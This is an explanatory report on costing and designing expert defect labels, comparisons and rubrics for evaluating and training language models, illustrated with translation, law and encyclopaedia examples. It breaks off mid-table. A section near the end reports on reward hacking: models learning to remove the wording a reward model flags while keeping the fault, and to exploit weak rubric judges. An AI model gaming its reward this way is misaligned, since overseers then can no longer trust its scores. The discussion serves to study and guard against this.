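*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter scheme than MQM, called ESA. The rater marks each error as minor or major without naming its type, then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The form adds the word "missing" after every translation, and the rater marks that word if the translation omits something. The same method would work for an encyclopaedia paragraph that leaves out a bridge's budget.

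They tested ESA on 13 sets of English-to-German translations, 12 by machines and one by people, from the 2023 edition of WMT, the annual machine-translation conference. At the time, WMT's main ranking relied on simple scores without marked errors, largely because MQM cost so much more. Eight bilingual raters used ESA, and ten translators from a different supplier repeated the ESA annotation. Ten professionals experienced with MQM used that scheme instead. Each group annotated 207 segments, usually paragraphs, from each of the 13 sets.

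The reference ranking came from MQM ratings that another panel had made for WMT. The 13 systems form 78 pairs, and ESA and the repeated MQM each ordered 74 of them (94.9%) as the reference did. Simple scores from the original campaign did worse. An MQM reference should, if anything, have favoured MQM, so the tie is a good result for ESA. But 78 overlapping pairs are too few to rule out a small difference, and the experiment covered only one language pair.

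ESA was also quicker. Raters took breaks of up to several hours, so the researchers compared median times instead of totals.

| Measure | MQM | ESA | Reduction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over all segments | 38 seconds | 29 seconds | 23% |
| Average of each rater's median | 49 seconds | 34 seconds | 32% |

Wages added more to the cost of MQM than annotation time did. Kocmi and colleagues paid the MQM professionals twice the hourly rate of the ESA raters, so a typical segment cost 2.6 to 2.9 times as much with MQM as with ESA. At equal wages, it would have cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. Some of the higher wage pays for training the professionals had already received elsewhere, whereas the ESA raters only completed a short tutorial built into the form.

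These times probably don't isolate how long raters take to choose categories. Different people used the two schemes, and some people read faster than others. The MQM professionals also averaged only 0.53 errors per segment, so the median segment may well have had none, and raters choose a category only when they mark an error. A panel that marked as many errors as the original WMT panel, over six times as many, would spend far more time on categories.

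Kocmi and colleagues also estimate, but did not measure, that an MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a simple score. If MQM raters earn twice as much, a tenfold cost means they take five times as long, so a simple score for one of these paragraphs would take only 8 to 10 seconds. That is hardly enough time to read the paragraph and its translation. The estimate is more plausible for a panel that marks several errors in every segment.

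Despite its success at ranking, ESA produced less complete marks than MQM in an attention check, in which the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM raters, but they marked the damaged words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. An ESA rater can lower the score without marking anything, which is fine for ranking systems but not for locating faults. When the researchers calculated the ranking from the ESA marks alone, it got worse.

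MQM's extra detail wasn't very stable either. When the same professionals labelled the same documents again two months later, only 29.3% of their marks overlapped with a mark from the first round, and 18.9% both overlapped and had the same category. So even when a rater marked the same place twice, the category matched only about two-thirds of the time. A developer who pays for categories will probably need many labels before the counts are reliable.

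### What buyers pay

Public prices are scarce, and most are for simpler work than marking defects. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, note that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human labels. They cite older figures of $0.67 for a preference label from Google Cloud's rating service (Lee et al., 2024) and an estimated $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example answer (Kiela et al., 2021).

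Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI estimate that labelling each preference pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the estimate understates the labour.

| What the buyer gets | Price | What the price covers |
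|---|---|---|
| Preference label, Skywork | $0.10–$0.70 | Estimated cost per pair, with the researchers' own labelling unpaid |
| Preference label, Google Cloud | $0.67 | One human judgment bought from a rating service |
| Written example answer | $0.50–$1.00 | Writing an answer to a request that already exists |
| Coded rating task, Kunilovskaya and colleagues | About €88 | Staff time for at least two readings and adjudication, 26 entries |

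None of the cheap labels could have come from a well-paid specialist reading a long text, because at $60 an hour, $0.70 pays for 42 seconds of work. Lambert's range for 2026, from about $1 to more than $10 a label, would pay for a few minutes of expert reading, but $10 covers only ten minutes at that rate.

The difference matters when using another project's budget as a guide. Liu and colleagues, as a planning example, assume $0.50 per human label, so $50,000 buys 100,000 labels. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs six minutes per label, each label costs $6 and the same budget buys about 8,300.

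### One budget, three designs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of encyclopaedia paragraphs and pays experts $60 an hour, with one expert judging each pair. Comparing a pair takes 6 minutes, or 15 if the expert also labels the defects in both texts. These figures are assumptions, and a pilot on 20 or 30 pairs would show how far off the times are.

Having the experts compare all 1,000 pairs costs $6 per pair, or $6,000. Having them label every pair as well raises the total to $15 per pair, or $15,000. The developer can also have them compare all the pairs but label only a random fifth, which costs 800 × $6 + 200 × $15 = $7,800.

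The budget so far leaves out preparation. If drafting and revising the categories takes 40 hours, and five raters each spend 6 hours on training and calibration, preparation adds $4,200 to either design with defect labels at the same hourly rate.

| Design | Rater hours on pairs | Cost of judging | Cost with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all | 100 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Compare all, label a random fifth | 130 | $7,800 | $12,000 |
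| Compare and label all | 250 | $15,000 | $19,200 |

Labelling only a fifth of the pairs now looks like worse value. It adds $6,000 to the cost of comparing, or $30 for each labelled pair, while labelling all of them adds $13,200, or about $13 a pair. The smaller job costs more per pair because the developer has to write the guidelines however few texts the experts label. A team that can reuse its categories and raters on the next project avoids most of this setup cost, which is a reason to keep a panel together.

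The hourly rate may also be too low. If people trained in the categories cost twice as much, as they did in the ESA experiment, labelling all the pairs would cost $30,000 before preparation, and labelling a fifth would cost $10,800. Three copy-editors who can each spare 20 hours a week would need about four weeks to label everything, and about two to label a fifth. Having a second expert label the chosen fifth independently would add $3,000 at the original rate, plus the time to settle disagreements.

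### What the smaller sample gives up

A fifth of the pairs contains 400 texts. If experts find editorialising in 10% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for all 2,000 texts. Four hundred texts are enough to show that editorialising is common, but probably too few to show that one model does it in 10% of texts and another in 15%, because with 200 texts from each model the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points.

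Rare faults are a bigger problem. If one text in 200 credits its own analysis to a real source that contains nothing like it, a sample of 400 texts has a 13% chance of including no example. A developer who suspects a serious but rare fault should search for it separately and exclude those texts from the estimate of how common the fault is.

The other 800 pairs also have no defect labels for training. With editorialising in 10% of texts, the developer gets about 40 examples of it instead of 200. Forty may be enough to write better guidelines, but it is not many for training a model to detect the fault.

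The fifth of pairs that raters label has to be chosen at random. If raters choose the pairs themselves, they will probably pick those with the most obvious faults, and the counts won't describe the rest. The form should select the pairs and tell the rater only after they have picked a winner, so that nobody reads the sampled pairs more carefully. It should then ask for the labels straight away, because having the experts reread the same 200 pairs a month later would cost about $1,200.

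### Cheaper ways to label everything

Kocmi and colleagues tested dropping the defect categories and could detect no loss when ranking translation systems. But a developer who wants to reduce editorialising needs labels that identify it, and dropping the categories removes that information. The researchers accept this limit, since they designed ESA to evaluate systems, not to diagnose them. A list of only the two or three faults the developer plans to fix would probably keep much of the saving, because it is quick to learn and leaves fewer borderline choices. This is a guess, since the ESA experiment didn't include a short list.

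**Classifying the spans later** means that raters mark faults without categories, and somebody else sorts the marks if the developer turns out to need a breakdown. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this but didn't try it. It could be cheap. If 1,000 pairs produce 2,000 marks and sorting one takes 20 seconds, the job takes about 11 hours and costs $670. The developer can also change the categories without paying anyone to read the full texts again.

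However, nobody can classify a fault that the first rater didn't mark, and a rater without a list of categories may not think of "Critics say" as a fault. The second person may also misread the reason for a mark, especially on a sentence like the one that divided Dora and Emil. Asking the first rater to explain each mark in three or four words would help, but it would use up some of the time saved.

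**Labelling only the losing text** roughly halves the extra work. If both texts take equally long to label, each pair takes 10.5 minutes instead of 15, and 1,000 pairs cost $10,500. The real saving is likely to be smaller, because losing texts tend to have more faults to mark. The ESA experiment did not include this option either, and there is a serious objection to it.

Labelling defects only in the losing texts doesn't show which defects affected the choice. Suppose experts find editorialising in 30% of the losing texts. If it also occurs in 28% of the winning texts, it had little to do with which text won, but if it occurs in only 5% of them, it probably mattered a lot. Labelling only the losing texts also exaggerates how common editorialising is, since in the second case the rate over all the texts is 17.5%. A rater who has just rejected a text may also look for faults that justify the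 choice.

A developer can fix much of this by having experts label both texts in a random fifth of the pairs and only the losing text in the others. Assuming the same even split of time, this costs $11,400, which is $900 more than labelling only the losing texts and $3,600 less than labelling everything. The random fifth lets the developer compare losing texts with winning ones, while the other pairs add more examples of each fault. If the developer needs only the rates, labelling just the random fifth is better value.

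An expert could instead spend the same nine minutes **correcting the text**. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of example answers and preference pairs. When both kinds of data cost the same and there were fewer than 1,000 training examples in total, example answers alone worked best. An expert who rewrites the losing paragraph produces an example answer, and the edits also show where the faults were, as they do in Chakrabarty and colleagues' corpus. But Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments covered summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, and didn't test corrected drafts. Removing two bad phrases may also leave an article dull or incomplete.

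## Do defect labels rank texts better than a plain comparison?

Defect labels cost more than comparisons, so a developer who only wants a ranking has reason to buy them only if they make it more accurate. The closest studies suggest that they usually don't. The better argument for defect labels is that a model may learn more from training data that identifies the faulty sentence.

### From marks to a score

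Freitag and colleagues used these weights to turn MQM marks into a score:

| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whole segment too garbled to count as a translation | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the raters, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). To choose the weights, the researchers fixed minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for major ones (the MQM standard recommends 10). They resampled the ratings to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was at each value. A weight of 5 best balanced stability with the ability to tell systems apart. The researchers didn't consult readers, so we don't know whether one mistranslation bothers readers as much as five clumsy phrases.

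The weight given to each defect can decide which of two texts ranks higher. Suppose draft C of the footbridge article gives the wrong opening year, a major defect, and has two vague attributions, which are minor defects. Draft D has the right year but four vague attributions.

| Weight of a major defect | Draft C | Draft D | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | D |

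An encyclopaedia editor would probably prefer D, because readers can see that "Critics say" is vague but have no reason to doubt a date. Any weight above 2 ranks D higher. But if D had eight vague attributions, the weight would have to be above 6.

Rankings of whole systems are much less sensitive to the weight given to major errors. By a rough recalculation from Freitag and colleagues' published averages, lowering that weight from 5 to 1 would swap at most two pairs of neighbouring machine systems in the German ranking of ten. Systems that made more major errors generally made more minor ones too, so either weight gives nearly the same order. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, where a text with one serious fault is often compared with a text with several small ones.

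Adding up defects also penalises long texts. If two writers each make one minor error every 50 words, a 400-word article scores 8 and a 200-word article scores 4, although they are equally well written. Freitag and colleagues limited raters to five marks per segment partly to reduce this effect. Dividing by the number of words removes the penalty but rewards padding, since adding 200 words of error-free filler to the shorter article would halve its error rate.

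Defect labels can't rank a pair of texts when neither has a marked defect. If marks fell at random at the MQM professionals' rate of 0.53 per segment, this would happen in about 35% of pairs. Someone comparing those texts directly could still prefer the one that explains its subject more clearly.

Results from translation are similar. In the ESA experiment, raters' overall scores ranked systems better than the sum of their error marks did. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Song and colleagues in which raters agreed with each other more when they compared two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one translation at a time.

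### Lawyers try both methods

There is a more detailed test from law, although it used rubrics instead of marked defects. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising US lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged documents for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or planning questions for a client interview.

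A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the documents. For each task, the researchers told it to write documents at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) on six qualities, including precision and analytical depth. Each lawyer saw one document from each level. On some tasks the lawyers compared every pair, and on others they scored the three documents with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubrics awarded points for expected content and subtracted them for faults such as invented facts.

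| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The two accuracy measures look very different because the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task before comparing the resulting order with the intended one. A single comparison matched the intended order only two-thirds of the time, but each pair of levels got at least 11 comparisons per task, and together these usually gave the right order. Even when averaged, rubric scores put the excellent level above the good one in only 53% of tasks, close to chance, while pooled comparisons did so in 83%.

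Most rubric criteria did little to separate excellent documents from intermediate ones. On individual criteria that awarded points, the two tied in about three-quarters of comparisons. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% and lower in 10.5%.

The deductions for faults are the part of the rubrics closest to defect labels. Removing them changed the lawyers' rankings little but greatly changed those of another language model, GPT-5.4. It had deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate documents and 3.0 from excellent ones. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The excellent documents were typically twice as long, so they probably contained more that the model could deduct points for.

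Length is also the main reason to doubt the comparisons. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Two minutes is also a short time to compare legal documents. In half the pairs, one document was longer by about 600 words or more, so most people would need more than two minutes just to read the longer one. The lawyers had often read one or both documents in an earlier comparison, but some may also have taken length as a sign of thoroughness.

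Yang and colleagues tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for 300 of their earlier pairs. They kept each excellent document and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs, and now they chose it in only 43.7%. If Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer, both in percentage points, then

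50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing therefore went with length. At equal lengths, this model predicts that they would choose the excellent document 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. That comparison is only rough, because the follow-up used a selection of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The model also assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. And longer legal advice may really be better if it covers more of the client's problem.

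The intended order isn't a perfect standard either. An attorney with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but telling a model to be excellent doesn't guarantee better work. When comparing texts, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been poorer judges, or they may have valued something the prompts didn't ask for.

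A rubric also differs from a set of defect labels, which can record faults that nobody anticipated. The criteria in a sample of five of these rubrics checked completeness more often than any other quality. Defect labels might therefore have done better than the rubrics, but they would still have needed weights and penalized longer documents.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar result with paintings, where text length can't be the explanation. Panels of five experts both rated and compared the same Chinese paintings, 150 in all. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments. Experts who agree can all be wrong, but the result supports the idea that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and comparisons are the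 better choice when only a ranking is needed.

### What detailed feedback adds to training

A ranking doesn't tell a model which sentence to change. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested whether that information helps. Raters marked three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind and combined them:

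reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness − drift penalty

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each fault, and the drift penalty is the same as in ordinary RLHF. The rewards for relevance and factuality come at the end of each phrase or sentence, and the reward for completeness at the end of the answer. In Text B, a reward model for neutrality could penalise the sentence containing "a shameful waste of public money" but not the first sentence. An ordinary reward model gives one number for the whole text, without identifying which words raised or lowered it.

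One of their experiments tests the effect of location alone. The researchers trained a small model to avoid toxic language, using the same automatic detector to score either the whole text or each sentence. The most toxic of four attempts at each request had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with whole-text scores and 0.081 after training with sentence scores. The model trained with sentence scores also learned faster. However, the researchers measured toxicity with the same detector that had supplied the reward.

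On the factual questions, fine-grained rewards beat ordinary preference training on all three kinds of fault, in both human and automatic evaluations. These evaluations favoured the method somewhat because they measured the same faults that the rewards targeted. Both models were also very small by current standards.

Wu and colleagues found that marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing all six pairs from a set of four answers. Raters often disagreed about exactly where a fault began and ended, but they agreed more on each kind of fault than on which answer was better. Song and colleagues found the reverse in translation. Wu's raters likely agreed more on faults because they used only three broad categories and could check each sentence against supplied passages.

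To train Sparrow, a chatbot that Glaese and colleagues described in 2022, DeepMind asked raters which reply they preferred and, in separate tasks, whether a reply broke a particular rule. It trained reward models on both kinds of judgment and used the models together.

More recent work replaces the marked faults with rubrics. Yang and colleagues cite two such studies. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reported that training with checklists worked better than training with preference-based reward models for following instructions. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics beat a language model's overall scores in medicine and science. Many tasks in these fields have fairly clear right answers, and Yang and colleagues doubt that the results automatically carry over to law.

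### A reward model trained on edits

Experts' corrections can also serve as preference labels. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a writing-quality reward model, WQRM, on 1,000 pairs of draft and edited paragraphs from the LAMP corpus and on the writers' scores out of 10. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its draft and didn't give the model the defect categories.

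WQRM averaged 74.3% on five sets of writing judgments, but its results varied widely.

| Test set | Texts compared | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and machine | 1,120 | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Mixed | 144 | 80.6% |
| LAMP | Machine drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Human only | 300 | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | Machine only, judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% |

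A commercial detector of machine-written text scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so that set mostly tests whether a program can recognise human writing. The average on the other four sets is 67.9%. On LM Arena, WQRM did no better than chance, perhaps because ordinary users had different preferences from the professional writers whose edits it learned from.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested WQRM on new texts. Language models wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and then 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edit and the edit that WQRM scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, with 1 the best, so choosing among the edits helped much more than editing alone. Across all pairs, the writers preferred the higher-scoring text 66% of the time. This rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one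 point, but when they differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the scores only 55% of the time.

These results suggest that experts' corrections are useful training data, even in small amounts. They don't show whether corrections are better than comparisons, because the researchers had no reward model trained on plain comparisons that the same writers made of the same paragraphs. A general-purpose reward model trained on preferences averaged 60.5% on the five sets, but its training data was very different.

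### Using both kinds of label

Different kinds of label can complement each other. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model first on overall scores and then on comparisons. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, slightly higher than their best models trained on either kind alone. Developers could also combine defect labels with comparisons.

The cheapest way to collect defect labels is to have raters give defects as reasons for their choice. A rater who prefers Text A marks "a shameful waste of public money" in Text B as editorialising, without listing every smaller fault. The developer can later find all the pairs that a text lost because of editorialising. It is less clear whether the reasons help a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out a rater's reasons before naming the winner and another to name only the winner. The model that named only the winner scored higher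 (90.0 against 88.1). But they had only about 6,600 pairs with reasons, all in free prose, and they suggest that more structured reasons might give a different result.

Developers can also give each defect its own reward, as Wu and colleagues did, and add these to a reward learned from comparisons:

total = r − w × D

Here r is the reward from comparisons, D is the text's defect score and w sets how much defects count. Suppose the comparison model gives Text A 0.2 and the livelier Text B 0.7. Text A has no defects, and Text B has two major ones under the rule that Dora and Emil needed, so its D is 10. With w = 0.1, Text B's total falls to −0.3 and Text A ranks higher. With w = 0.04, Text B still ranks higher, by 0.3 to 0.2. A developer can change w without paying for new labels, but somebody has to choose it, and the separate rewards may conflict, as Wu and colleagues saw with their three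 reward models. Wang and colleagues found that a model predicting five qualities did slightly worse than one predicting overall helpfulness, at 92.4 against 93.0.

A third option is to rank texts by the comparison alone and use defect labels to check the result. If a rater prefers Text B despite its score of 10, the form flags the pair for a second expert. The rater may have slipped, or Text B may have a strength that the defect list doesn't cover. If 60 of 1,000 pairs are flagged and the second expert spends 15 minutes on each at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $900. The check also requires defect labels for both texts. Simply dropping the flagged pairs would be a mistake, because the remaining preferences would then agree with the list by design. For many developers, this check is probably the safest use of the labels, since the model is never rewarded just for avoiding the listed defects.

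### Dropping the sign and keeping the fault

Rewarding a model for avoiding defects can teach it to avoid the wording that the reward model recognises. For example, suppose a model learns to rewrite Text B like this:

> The Ostrey Bridge is a steel footbridge over the River Lenn. It opened in 1998 at a cost of £4.2 million, more than the town could justify. The council ignored repeated warnings about the foundations.

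A reward model that has mainly learned to spot words like "shameful" and phrases like "Critics say" would detect no defects and lower the defect score from 10 to 0. A careful editor would still mark two major defects, an opinion and an accusation without a source. The text is arguably worse, because readers no longer learn that the accusation came from critics. A model could also write only "The Ostrey Bridge is a footbridge" and avoid every defect except the omissions.

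Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" similarly warns against treating the signs it lists as the problem itself, because removing them could just make machine-written text harder to detect. For example, an article that lacks a source still lacks one after someone deletes "marking a pivotal moment" from it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much models exploit written criteria. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, using another model to judge its answers against rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and had three stronger models check whether the answers met them. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models found unmet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, the share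 stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

The judges often credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, or read into it something that wasn't there. A comparable mistake would be to give a footbridge article the points for naming every critic when it names one and calls the rest "others".

A stronger judge didn't fix faults that the rubrics left out. After training with the strong judge, models judging with the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but models judging overall quality without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics only awarded points for things an answer should contain, so Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test penalties for defects. Language models also did all the judging. A direct test would be to train a model to avoid listed defects, then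 ask editors who hadn't seen the list to mark its texts.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for problems with rubrics, some of which would also suit defect lists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that when a reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It instead groups criteria so that a text earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. For an encyclopaedia, a developer could similarly decide that a text with a false date never ranks above one without, however many vague attributions the other has. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, making it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training starts.

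Reward models trained on plain comparisons have the same basic weakness. *RubricArmor* cites work by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training too hard against such a model eventually lowered the quality it was meant to measure. Whatever the reward, developers need a separate check to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues used an independent medical test. When they trained a model with the weak judge, its test score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's reward was still rising.

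## How do the same labels show later what a model does badly?

After experts have labelled the defects in a model's texts, the developer can count the labels and draw up a defect profile, which gives the share of texts with each defect, broken down by model, version and kind of text. This diagnostic evaluation gives the developer a list of defects to fix, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, each write encyclopaedia entries on the same 1,000 subjects, half of them structures such as bridges and half living people. Experts mark the defects in the entries and choose the better entry on each subject. Each model wins 500 times.

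| Share of texts with the defect | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Editorialising, structures | 4% | 3% |
| Editorialising, people | 24% | 5% |
| Vague attribution, structures | 3% | 13% |
| Vague attribution, people | 5% | 15% |

Alder and Birch win equally often, but their developers need to fix different defects. Alder editorialises mainly about people, so its developer could add biographies to the training requests. Birch attributes claims vaguely in entries about both people and structures, perhaps because it can't look up sources. Alder is the better choice for a publisher who only needs entries about structures.

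A tie can also mean that both models write equally badly. Chakrabarty and colleagues raise the same objection to comparing two texts.

Overall rates depend on the mix of requests. Alder editorialises in 14% of these texts, but if the next round had 700 requests about people and 300 about structures, the figure would be 18% even if the model had not changed. Developers should therefore keep the mix fixed or compare versions within each kind of text.

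### Where human and machine translation differed

Freitag and colleagues produced an early profile of this kind when they broke down MQM penalty points by error type for machine translations and ordinary human translations (leaving out the reworded Human P). The figures are average points per segment, so lower is better.

| Error type | German, human | German, machine | English, human | English, machine |
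|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.69 | 3.22 |
| Grammar | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Omission | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Addition | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Segment too garbled to mark | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| All types, including others | 0.83 | 2.41 | 3.53 | 5.33 |

Mistranslation accounts for 63% of the gap between human and machine translations into German, and 85% of the gap from Chinese into English. In German, machines were penalized 28 times as much as people for garbled segments, but those segments account for only 5% of the gap, so a fault with a large ratio can still matter little to the total.

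Human translators did worse than machines on additions in both language pairs, and on omissions in Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy for fluency. A single score would not have shown that the machines did better on any type of error.

The profile also separates systems of similar quality. Freitag and colleagues describe one German system, eTranslation, as excellent in fluency but weaker in accuracy, and another, Tohoku, as average in fluency but outstanding in accuracy. Their narrower categories show that all of eTranslation's lead in fluency comes from punctuation. Without it, the two score 0.242 and 0.236. Much of the punctuation difference may be in quotation marks and spacing, which a simple program can correct. A developer who saw only the heading "fluency" might instead have retrained Tohoku to write more natural German.

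Errors also varied by document. Human translations into German stayed at about one minor error per segment across documents, while machine translations came close to that on some documents and were much worse on others. The systems tended to do badly on the same documents, which is a good reason to give every model the same requests.

### Few public profiles of language models

Expert profiles of current language models seem scarce. In 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues used professional writers' work on the LAMP paragraphs to compare GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that none wrote better than the others. They took this as a sign that different model families share limitations. The finding is dated, since developers have replaced all three models, and it mostly concerns fiction.

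The closest recent work, *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026), is about reviews of scientific papers. Eighteen experts with peer-review experience judged 1,800 reviews written by DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-30B. They looked for six defects, including misreadings of the paper, unsupported claims and hostile language. On 90 reviews that two experts labelled, agreement on whether a review was deficient at all was 0.64 (kappa).

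A defect profile built from these labels wouldn't show how often the models normally make each mistake. Duan and Li needed many examples of every defect to train a detector, so they had each model write nine reviews of each paper, six of them under instructions designed to produce a particular defect, such as misreading trends in figures. The sample also included only papers on which the original reviewers had disagreed widely. And the experts tagged defects only in reviews they had scored below 4 out of 5, so a good review with one misreading counts as having no defects.

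The instructions don't give the true rates either. Of the 90 DeepSeek reviews in the test set, 60 came from instructions to write badly, but the published results imply that experts judged only 28 deficient. At most, comparing the four models would show how readily each follows an instruction to review badly.

### How many texts does a profile need?

Suppose one model editorialises in 12% of its texts and another in 8%. The number of texts needed from each model is

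n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.12 and 0.08, n is about 880. Comparing and labelling 880 pairs costs $13,200 at the $15 a pair assumed earlier. If Chakrabarty and colleagues divided their paragraphs evenly, they had about 350 per model, which would give only a 42% chance of detecting this difference.

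The formula assumes that the two sets of texts are independent. If both models answer the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, the developer needs fewer requests. With a correlation of 0.3 between their faults, about 620 are enough.

Testing many defects at once raises the required sample size again. If two models are identical, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Running each test at the 0.5% level keeps the total risk near 5% but raises n from 880 to about 1,500. Choosing the two or three defects that matter before looking at the results keeps n smaller, and any surprises among the others can be checked in the next round.

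Freitag and colleagues estimated from simulations that experts would have to rate 951 segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to get close to the full study's ranking (a correlation of 0.9). These figures are for total scores, and measuring the rate of a single error type would probably take more ratings. With the total fixed at 900 ratings, the results were more accurate when raters judged three consecutive sentences from each document and covered more documents.

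### Correcting for raters' mistakes

So far the calculation assumes that raters find every fault. Suppose instead that they catch 60% of the texts that editorialise and wrongly flag 3% of the clean ones. If s is the share they catch, f the share they wrongly flag and p the true rate, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A true rate of 12% gives an observed rate of 9.8% (0.6 × 0.12 + 0.03 × 0.88), and 8% gives 7.6%. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.3, so the developer needs about 2,400 texts from each model instead of 880, which costs $36,000 at $15 a pair.

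Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For the first model, the corrected value is (0.0984 − 0.03) / 0.57 = 0.12. The correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the number of texts needed, because dividing by 0.57 increases the random error and the difference by the same factor.

To estimate s and f, the developer needs some texts whose faults are already known. Several experts can identify those faults by pooling their marks and checking each one. The developer then mixes the texts into the raters' ordinary work and counts what they catch and what they wrongly flag. Even with 150 clean texts, the estimate of f has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. If f were 5% instead of 3%, the corrected rates would be 8.8% and 4.7% instead of 12% and 8%. The models would still differ by about 4 points, so comparisons between them are more reliable than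 absolute rates.

This holds only if raters are equally good at spotting both models' faults. Suppose the editorialising from the model with the 12% rate is politely worded, as in "marking a pivotal moment for the town", and raters catch only 40% of the texts that contain it. The model's observed rate falls to 7.4%, slightly below the other model's 7.6%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. The known texts should therefore come from both models, and s and f should be calculated separately for each.

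Using two raters per text makes the rates less dependent on the correction, but it doesn't reduce the reading. If each rater independently catches 60% of the defects, together they catch 84%, and checking their marks might reduce wrong flags to 1%. The developer would then need about 1,200 texts per model, each read twice, so the total is still 2,400 readings, plus the checking.

### Losing and disputed texts

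If raters labelled only the texts that lost a comparison, a defect profile built from those labels will exaggerate how common most defects are. It can also make the better model look worse. Suppose two models both editorialise in 10% of texts, but the stronger one wins 70% of their comparisons. Its editorialising texts lose 60% of the time, and the weaker model's lose 90% of the time. Editorialising would then appear in 20% of the stronger model's labelled texts but only about 13% of the weaker model's.

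| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of editorialising | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all its texts that lose | 30% | 70% |
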